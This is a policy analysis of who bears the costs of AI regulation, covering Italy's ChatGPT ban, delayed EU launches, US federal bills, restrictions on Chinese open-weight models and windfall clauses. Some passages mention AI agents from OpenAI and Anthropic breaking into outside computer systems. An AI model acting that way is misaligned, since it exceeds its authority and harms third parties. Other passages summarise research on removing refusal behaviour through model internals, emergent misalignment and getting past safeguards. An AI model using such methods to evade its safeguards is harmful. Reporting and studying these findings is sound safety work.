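*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered, a loss of one working day per programmer, or roughly 5% of the working days in the ban. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so many programmers probably regained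 access to ChatGPT by disguising where they were.

The same researchers later weakened this result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used daily data on more than 36,000 users and separated them by experience. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Even the direction of the average effect is therefore doubtful. Programmers rely on far stronger tools in 2026, so a similar ban would probably disrupt them more.

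Investors appear to have expected larger losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in the least exposed. Part of that gap may reflect fear of further restrictions, since a four-week interruption could hardly cost a company 9% of its value.

Late releases are more common than bans. These products reached the EU well after their first launch elsewhere:

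| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

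None of these delays came from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because those duties began in August 2025. Ireland's data protection regulator objected to Bard and to Meta's use of Europeans' posts for training, while Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. A company may also launch late in Europe because it lacks staff or computing power, and it has an interest in blaming the law instead. The table shows how long users can wait when companies face legal uncertainty, but not how long they would wait for a licence.

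The cost of such a wait to a user is the difference in value between the new product and the best one still available. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was about $98. At that rate, going without any chatbot for three months would cost a user about $294. Having to use last year's model instead of the new one might cost only $10 a month. If 50 million people waited three months for the new model, they would lose $1.5 billion in total, about three times what the developer in the earlier example loses from a 90-day delay. Each user would lose only $30, so few would write to their representative about it.

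### How the bills became stricter

Events seem to have affected the federal bills more than lobbying did. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their first draft, in June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about dangerous AI.

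The July version overrode fewer state powers and gave the government emergency authority. OpenAI's agents then attacked outside computer systems. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by asking for new wording on keeping models contained. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care and a power to block releases, though companies could challenge a block in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.

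Developers helped make regulation respectable. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He also praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, which Amodei had proposed the day before. But Schiff's MONITOR Act goes beyond anything in Anthropic's leaked draft. The companies' support may have made a bill more likely without letting them choose its contents.

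Investors have had less success in shaping the text of the bills. The super PAC network Leading the Future wants federal law to override state laws. The June and July bills and the Senate draft all did this to some extent, but none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. The network's poor results in competitive races may have contributed to this shift. But a change of sponsors explains it at least as well, since Obernolte had wanted to override state laws and has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The provision could easily return in any bill that needs many Republican votes.

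Opponents of a bill also win when Congress doesn't vote on it. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing for a vote on their own bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Congress does not vote on most bills, so it is hard to tell how much of this inaction industry lobbying caused.

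The White House has probably mattered most. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the June order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. But it also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that same month to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. A developer that knows the government can do this has a reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" review.

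On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they face no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and reviews by company boards.

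Hashim and colleagues suggest that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. That could make the bill easier for Trump to accept, or let him argue that no law is needed. An approval rule is more likely to pass than it was at the start of the year, but even with their new majorities, Democrats would need either a two-thirds vote in each house or the signature of Trump, who ruled out licensing in June.

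## Limits on open-weight models: start-ups, researchers and Chinese developers

A government can forbid developers to publish model weights, forbid people to use the models, or put indirect pressure on the companies that use and host them. The American dispute of 2026 was mostly about use and indirect pressure, because the models that worried American officials were Chinese, and American law can't easily stop Chinese developers from publishing weights.

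### Who each rule binds

A ban on releasing open-weight models applies to developers in the countries that adopt it. In the United States these would include Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, as well as universities and non-profits. Users would lose the models that these developers would otherwise have released. If the United States acted alone, Chinese developers would gain, because they would have fewer open-weight competitors.

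A ban on use puts the legal burden on the companies that run the models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) names several that would have to stop using Chinese models if the ban covered them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, and Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a version of Kimi.

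Indirect measures bind other parties:

| Measure | Who must obey | Who else may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting liability | Cloud companies that run Chinese models for others | Start-ups that rent the models from them |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies | Software companies whose products contain a restricted model |
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | American suppliers of the listed developer | The developer, and American users who become wary of its models |
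| Disclosure rule | Companies that use Chinese models | Chinese developers and the companies that host their models |

In 2025 the Trump administration considered a rule that, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. A cloud company that earns little from such a model would probably drop it rather than accept an open-ended risk, so the start-ups renting it would bear much of the burden.

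Procurement bans can affect companies far down the supply chain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two such bans before Congress. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted Chinese model, even if an American company wrote the software. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by adapting, compressing or merging a restricted model or by training on its outputs. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and the Defense Department might have to rebuild it for both, because maintaining two versions is expensive.

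The Entity List is an odd tool for restricting American use of Chinese models. It requires American suppliers to obtain a hard-to-get licence before they sell to a named company, but a start-up that downloads a developer's weights isn't selling it anything. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to apply export controls to what American companies import. Officials who favoured a listing still expected it to cut off American access, and it might do so in practice if lawyers and cloud companies decided the models were no longer worth the risk.

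### Copies that nobody can recall

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-weight model up to then. At four bits per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A later ban can make it illegal to use a copy, but officials can't find every drive. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests this could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce.

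Running the model is much harder than storing it. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.4-terabyte model needs at least 18 chips. Few start-ups own that many, and most would rent the model from a hosting company that officials can identify and fine. A ban would therefore work fairly well against law-abiding American companies, but a foreign hacker or a well-funded criminal group could keep using the model. Smaller open models, which run on a single chip or a laptop, would escape both kinds of control.

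Downloaded copies also become outdated. If a ban stopped new downloads, a start-up that kept using its old copy would lose little in the first month, but more each time its foreign competitors adopted a better model. A survey taken just after the ban would therefore miss most of the loss.

### The dispute of summer 2026

American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models for at least a year before the dispute became public. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that the Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against them as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred light regulation blocked the effort. An interagency committee also approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. On 17 June 2026 it emerged that the administration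 had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights. The model came close to the best American ones and cost much less to use. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the launch had revived efforts inside the administration to ban leading Chinese models. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into Chinese models, and he raised the possibility of sanctions.

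On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups and other organisations, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump, the Commerce Secretary and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, through a new group called the Little Tech Association. The signatories asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading abroad and would act as a "tax on intelligence" at home, a phrase quoted in IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026).

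That evening Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Some researchers doubted this, because Fable had only become publicly available again on 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 reported in *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said distillation alone could not produce such a model in that time. The timing is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build the whole model from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out some copying near the end of training or from earlier Claude models.

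Larger companies joined in on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter accepts that nobody can control weights after their release, but argues that defenders need strong models too and that lawmakers should avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It does not mention China. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

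Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for tighter limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

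The White House's testing framework, which it showed to companies on 4 August, did not cover released open models. Xinhua reported that American open-weight models were exempt from review at first but could become subject to it if their abilities jumped. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed a bill to promote American open models. The Commerce Department would identify barriers to their adoption and work with American companies to remove them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans' office. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that the bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

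By mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. In November it was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. AsiaOne's sources described the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

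### Start-ups or Beijing?

The start-ups can't have caused the June decision to hold off, because it came five weeks before their letter. The reported reason is relations with Beijing, and the list of companies fits that explanation. Along with DeepSeek, the administration spared CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker that American start-ups had not campaigned to protect.

Relations with Beijing were still a reason for caution after July. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington on 24 September, and a blacklisting in the weeks before it would have been awkward. The administration might well have waited even without the letter.

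The companies' influence is easier to see in the form that later proposals took. The start-ups asked for targeted measures, and those that have advanced since mostly target government purchasing, so the typical start-up can still use Kimi. AsiaOne's sources mention industry's anger and Beijing's together. If Beijing's reaction had been the only concern, the administration could have chosen measures that were harsher on American users and gentler on Chinese companies, such as strict hosting liability for security breaches, which it considered in 2025 but didn't return to.

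This evidence doesn't separate the start-ups' influence from that of the much larger companies that wrote two days later. Nvidia and Microsoft have far better access to the White House. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had already publicly supported open-weight AI. Advisers with similar views had blocked restrictions in 2025, before the association existed.

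The most likely explanation is that relations with Beijing were enough to stop a blacklisting, and that American companies together made a broad ban on use less likely. The start-ups may have helped by giving the campaign sympathetic victims, as founders did in the fight over SB 1047, but their separate effect was probably small. That effect could grow if relations with Beijing worsen, because the start-ups' objections would then be one of the few remaining reasons against restrictions.

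### What open models save their users

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, contains the best-known estimate of the money at stake. They compared prices, usage and benchmark scores using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and cost users about six times as much on average as open ones. Open models typically reached around 90% of the closed models' performance at release and then caught up.

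Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where people paid for a closed model even though a cheaper open one scored at least as well. Moving those users to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion in 2025.

A ban on open models would take away savings that users already had, whereas the $24.8 billion measures savings they had not made. Nagle and Yue's averages allow a rough estimate of the existing savings. If an open token costs $1 and a closed one $6, users who buy 20 open tokens for every 80 closed ones spend $20 + $480 = $500. Buying all 100 from closed developers would cost $600, or 20% more. The $24.8 billion implies a market of roughly $35 billion, so losing every open model would have cost users about $7 billion a year.

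Even that is probably too high for the users it covers, because some would choose cheaper closed models or send fewer requests. But it leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, since their traffic doesn't go through OpenRouter. Benchmarks can also miss differences in reliability that make a closed model worth its price. Nagle has advised the Linux Foundation, which supports open software and signed the July letter, but the estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates from one marketplace to the world economy.

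By July 2026, however, Chinese models accounted for nearly 60% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter, according to 华侨网. AsiaOne reports that the three most popular models there in October were all Chinese. At the same price ratio, switching entirely to closed models would double the bill, from $300 for 60 open tokens and 40 closed ones to $600 for 100 closed ones.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to shop around. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. The Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending, because their tokens are cheap. In the earlier example, the 60 open tokens account for only $60 of the $300.

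### A start-up that has to switch

Suppose a start-up's product reads 10 billion tokens a month and writes 2 billion. The table shows its yearly bill at the developers' list prices from late 2025, without discounts. Prices have changed since, but the calculation is the same.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | $0.60 | $2.50 | $132,000 |
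| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $720,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | $1.00 | $5.00 | $240,000 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | $0.25 | $2.00 | $78,000 |

The start-up's loss depends on its best remaining option, which may not be the most expensive closed model. If it used Kimi K2 and had to move to Sonnet, it would pay $588,000 more a year. Moving to Haiku would add $108,000, while moving to GPT-5 mini would save $54,000. But the start-up could have chosen GPT-5 mini before and didn't, so it probably expects worse results from it or values something else about Kimi, such as the freedom to adapt it. A ban limited to Chinese models would also leave American open-weight models available.

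Moving also has a one-off cost. The start-up has to rewrite its prompts, retest the product and replace any version of the model it had trained on its own data. If two engineers each cost $200,000 a year and spend three months on this, the start-up pays another $100,000.

The start-up's survival depends on how large these sums are compared with its sales. An extra $588,000 is about 20% of annual sales for a company that takes in $3 million a year, and more than the total annual sales of one that takes in $500,000. American rivals would face the same increase, but a competitor in London or Singapore could keep using Kimi and charge less than any of them.

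Harry Godfrey, the director of the Little Tech Association, called a ban an "existential threat to hundreds of companies" (quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He may be right, but public versions of the claim don't list the companies or include their financial accounts. A ban would seriously endanger businesses that resell AI output at a small margin, but not a company like Airbnb, which told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. Airbnb had reason to play down its use of Chinese models, though the start-ups also had reason to stress theirs.

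### Researchers who need the weights

Without open-weight models, researchers would find it harder to learn why a model gives an answer. They often need to read or change the numbers inside the model as it works, and developers of closed models rarely let outsiders do that. A cheaper subscription to a closed model wouldn't solve this, because it would only let researchers send questions and read answers.

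In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, some of them Chinese. They measured the average difference between each model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Erasing this one pattern of activity made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The study helped to explain why safety training is so easy to remove, and it required access to the models' internals, which ordinary chat services don't provide.

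Studies of tampering also need the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of models' training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training. Filtering is one of the few promising ways to make open-weight models safer, so a ban on releasing weights could hinder research that would make the ban less necessary.

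Other safety research can use a service that a closed developer controls. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. They found a similar but weaker effect in open models. Later researchers used small open models to find what had changed inside the model, which they could not have done through the fine-tuning service.

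| Kind of research | What it needs | Could a closed developer provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing answers and looking for ways around safeguards | Ordinary access, and permission to try | Yes, with free credits and legal protection |
| Studying the effects of further training | Fine-tuning | Mostly, through a paid service |
| Reading and changing internal activity | Activations and a way to edit them | In principle, by running researchers' code on its own machines |
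| Testing whether safeguards survive tampering | Weights, or unrestricted fine-tuning | Only with a very permissive programme |
| Repeating a study years later | A fixed copy of the model | Only if the developer never retires it |

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, shows that remote access to a model's internals can work. Researchers send it their code, which it runs on large models they couldn't afford to host. But the models it offers have open weights. A developer of closed models that set up a similar service would have to guard against theft, and it could refuse projects likely to embarrass it. Having an independent body choose the projects would make such refusals less of a problem.

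An American ban limited to Chinese models would do less damage, because researchers could use American open-weight models to study most questions about how such systems work. They would lose time where tools and results were built around Qwen, and would find it harder to compare models from different developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). No American model could replace Kimi or DeepSeek in a study of how safe those models are. The FIREWALL Act makes an exception for security research, which a wider ban could copy with little downside.

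### Other countries and the Chinese developers

An American ban on use would not apply in Nairobi or Jakarta, and companies there might gain a little from weaker American competition. A worldwide limit on release would hurt them far more. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Singapore's national AI programme built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Qwen. Without open weights, such a programme would have to train a model from scratch, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus, or depend on a foreign company that could raise prices or withdraw service.

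China could impose a similar loss by itself. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Unlike an American ban on use, export restrictions would stop Chinese developers from releasing new models abroad. Users there would keep their existing copies, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

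Chinese developers would lose less money from an American ban than their models' popularity suggests. When a start-up runs Kimi on its own servers or rents it from an American host, Moonshot may receive nothing, because it earns money mainly when customers pay it directly for access. Moonshot would also lose influence, feedback from American programmers and perhaps some investors' interest. A blacklisting would further limit its purchases of American technology, though Washington already kept the most advanced chips from China. American users may therefore bear more of the burden than the Chinese company the rule is meant to restrain.

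### Sellers of closed models

The start-up that moves from Kimi to Sonnet pays Anthropic $720,000 a year. Some of that covers the extra computing a larger model needs, and the rest is a transfer to Anthropic's shareholders. OpenAI and Google would gain in the same way. All three companies would also gain from a release ban that removed future competitors, though they all publish some research, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models.

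These gains don't fully explain their public positions. OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restrictions that would have helped them sell closed models. Signing had little downside for them because the letter's wording is general, and OpenAI was warning officials about powerful open models that same week. Anthropic refused to sign but opposed the ban that would have brought it customers. Its opposition is some evidence of sincerity, although developers who buy its products were also criticizing it heavily.

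Anthropic's alternative, mandatory testing, would still be harder on open developers than on closed ones. Suppose an open model and a closed model of equal ability each help a tester plan a cyberattack. The closed developer can add a filter, monitor its users and have the model tested again. The open developer can't rely on filters or monitoring, because a user can remove the filter and run the model in private. It has to remove the ability from the model itself or keep the weights closed. The difference in risk is real, but the same rule could stop Meta or Reflection AI from releasing a product while delaying Anthropic by a few weeks.

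Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells chips to whoever runs a model, so more models and cheaper AI mean more customers. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. If Washington restricted Chinese models but not American ones, Reflection would be among the clearest winners, and Nvidia's investment in it would offset some of what Nvidia lost elsewhere.

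### What attackers do with open models

The losses have to be weighed against the harm that limits might prevent. In late 2025 Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware that got its commands from a Qwen model during an attack. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers worldwide running open models and accepting requests from the internet. Criminals can use these computers without paying, and no developer monitors their requests.

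Safeguards on Chinese models have also been weak. When the US government's AI testing centre used a common trick for getting around safeguards in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Attackers don't need open weights. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Anthropic had earlier caught hackers it linked to the Chinese state using Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could close their accounts, which a developer can't do when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

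The strongest closed models were also more dangerous than Kimi K3, the model that started the dispute. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems that summer came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A ban on American business use would therefore impose most of the losses described here and prevent very little of this harm, because attackers would still have their copies. It might reduce other risks, such as hidden flaws in software that American companies depend on, but testing and hosting rules could address those with less burden on start-ups. A ban on release has a better chance of limiting misuse if it comes before a dangerous model is public and if China takes part. Amodei worries that attackers have a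 strong advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. A rule that took effect even a day after the publication of a model with that ability would be too late.

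## Windfall clauses: shareholders, future investors and managers

Unlike the other four proposals, a windfall clause would cost a developer large sums only if the developer became far more profitable than any company today. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They want companies to sign while such profits still look unlikely, because the expected cost of the promise is lowest then.

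### Rates that rise with profit

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Unlike a fixed dollar threshold, a share of world output does not become easier to reach as the economy grows. They treat profits above 1% of world output as a windfall and suggest illustrative rates that work like income tax bands. The company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that.

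Suppose world output is $120 trillion, slightly more than in 2025, and a developer earns 2% of it:

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| From 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | 10.45% on average | $250.8 billion |

The developer would give away 20 cents of the next dollar it earned, a marginal rate of 20%, but its average rate would be only about 10%. The average rate rises to 16% for a company earning 5% of world output and 34% for one earning 20%.

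In 2020 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple would have owed roughly $160 million on its pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year, when the lowest threshold was about $117 billion. These small early payments would give the company and the recipient some practice, and a court could later treat them as evidence that the company meant to keep its promise.

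The money would go to a separate body, which would be the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues want this body to spend effectively, be accountable to outsiders, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to the companies. They leave open whether it would pay individuals, governments or charities.

### The case that the promise is cheap

American directors must act in their company's interest, but this does not necessarily rule out giving away $251 billion a year. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows "reasonable" corporate donations. Its courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

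O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but that doesn't make them excessive pay for 2005.

Their main example is a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching profits of $5 trillion a year by 2060. It would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year, they value these payments at $64.9 billion if the firm succeeds, or $649 million after allowing for the 1% chance. They made a small mistake by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting instead of dividing by 1.1. The usual method gives $108 billion and $1.08 billion.

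They then compare the $649 million with the about $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. But the $649 million is the value of a permanent commitment, while Gilead's figure is one year's giving, so even $1.08 billion is modest by comparison.

The argument weakens as success becomes more likely. If the chance of success were 10% and the first payment ten years away, the same payments would cost an expected $207 billion. The company would also be worth far more, but its directors would find it harder to describe the promise as a cheap way to win goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive.

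Supporters of windfall clauses expect signatories to gain a better reputation, easier recruitment and some protection from hostile governments. Union Minière, a Belgian company, sought similar protection in 1946. It had made huge profits from mining uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs and, worried about criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the profits.

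### Today's shareholders and tomorrow's

Shareholders would probably bear most of the cost, and customers very little, at least at first. If a subscription price of $20 gives a developer its largest profit, $20 is still the best price when the developer has to give away a fifth of that profit.

Most of the cost of a windfall clause falls on the people who own shares when the company signs. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion after it raises $10 billion from new investors, who receive 10% of the shares. If a clause lowers its expected value to $95 billion, the new investors will ask for about 10.5% instead. Their shares are still worth $10 billion, while the existing owners' stake falls from $90 billion to $85 billion. Later investors who know about the clause pay less for their shares and so avoid most of the loss.

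### Does a 20% return fall to 5%?

A clause could still hurt customers and workers by making worthwhile projects too unprofitable to attract investors. In an online debate about the proposal, a critic imagined a moderately risky project with a pre-tax return of 20%. Corporate tax would take 25% of that return and the clause another 50%, leaving investors with a 5% return, too little to justify the risk.

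The arithmetic is right if the company gets no tax deduction for its gift. With a deduction limited to 10% of taxable income, investors would keep 5.5%. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of world output, or $12 trillion a year:

| Company's yearly profit, if world output is $120 trillion | Clause's rate on further profit | What remains of a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| Below $120 billion | 0% | 15% |
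| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | 14.8% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | 11% |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | 5% |

The high threshold therefore removes the problem for every existing company's ordinary projects, but not entirely for early investors in AI, because much of what they are paying for is a small chance of an enormous success. Suppose a stake costs $10 billion and has a 9% chance of being worth $60 billion, a 1% chance of being worth $700 billion, and a 90% chance of being worthless. Its expected value is $5.4 billion + $7 billion = $12.4 billion, a return of 24%. If a clause takes 10% of the $700 billion, the expected value falls to $11.7 billion and the return to 17%. In this example, the windfall makes up more than half of the stake's expected value, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues say that windfall profits make up very little of a company's present value because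 they are so unlikely.

The critic also cited work from the 1980s by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found that the best long-run tax on capital is zero because less investment eventually makes everyone poorer. Straub and Werning (2020) showed that this result often fails even in the original models, so it isn't decisive. Defenders of the clause concede that it would discourage some innovation, but reply that the public has already paid for much of AI's development through research and education, and that slowing innovation may be welcome when the innovation endangers other people. However, a charge on profits doesn't target dangerous innovation, since a careful company pays as much as an equally profitable reckless one.

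### Money that goes to rivals

An investor choosing between two equally good developers would prefer the one that hadn't signed a windfall clause. The developer more willing to share its gains might then lose the race for lack of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem is unavoidable.

One proposal would let a signatory pay the recipient in shares instead of cash, and sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. Paying in shares makes little difference, because it reduces the value of the existing owners' stake by as much as paying cash would. Exempting new shares would solve the problem for new investors but create a loophole. A start-up that signed early and then raised several rounds of exempt capital could end up with a clause that covered only 1% of its shares.

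A simpler solution is for all the leading developers to sign. Competition law might prevent this, since rivals would be agreeing on something that affects how much they can invest. The forum post *England & Wales & Windfalls* says it is unlikely but possible that British regulators would treat widespread, well-publicised adoption as an illegal arrangement. The promises would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The post advises developers not to advertise that they have signed, but without publicity a company would gain much less goodwill.

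### A fortune for managers to direct

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks (2023) argues that a windfall clause would benefit managers at shareholders' expense. A chief executive who owns a few per cent of a company could end up directing the charitable spending of half its profits. The executive couldn't spend the money on personal luxuries but could use it to fund political causes. Larks fears that this would make the AI race more dangerous, because executives with opposing politics would be desperate to stop each other from winning.

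The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of world output. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them, but that is still $251 billion a year, more than 25 times the Gates Foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion.

Commenters replied that the original proposal would pay an independent trust, not the chief executive. Larks answered that managers would have a lot of influence over how the trust was set up. Larks also knew of no company that had both signed such a promise and created a legally binding trust. Putting the board in charge might not help much, because many technology companies' boards are weak or full of the founder's friends. Larks proposed naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Equal cash payments to everyone would leave managers the least discretion, though they would be hard to deliver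 worldwide.

### Promises a court might not enforce

A company earning 2% of world output could afford better lawyers than almost anyone who sued it. If it owed $251 billion and thought a court was 40% likely to make it pay, it could expect to save about $150 billion by refusing.

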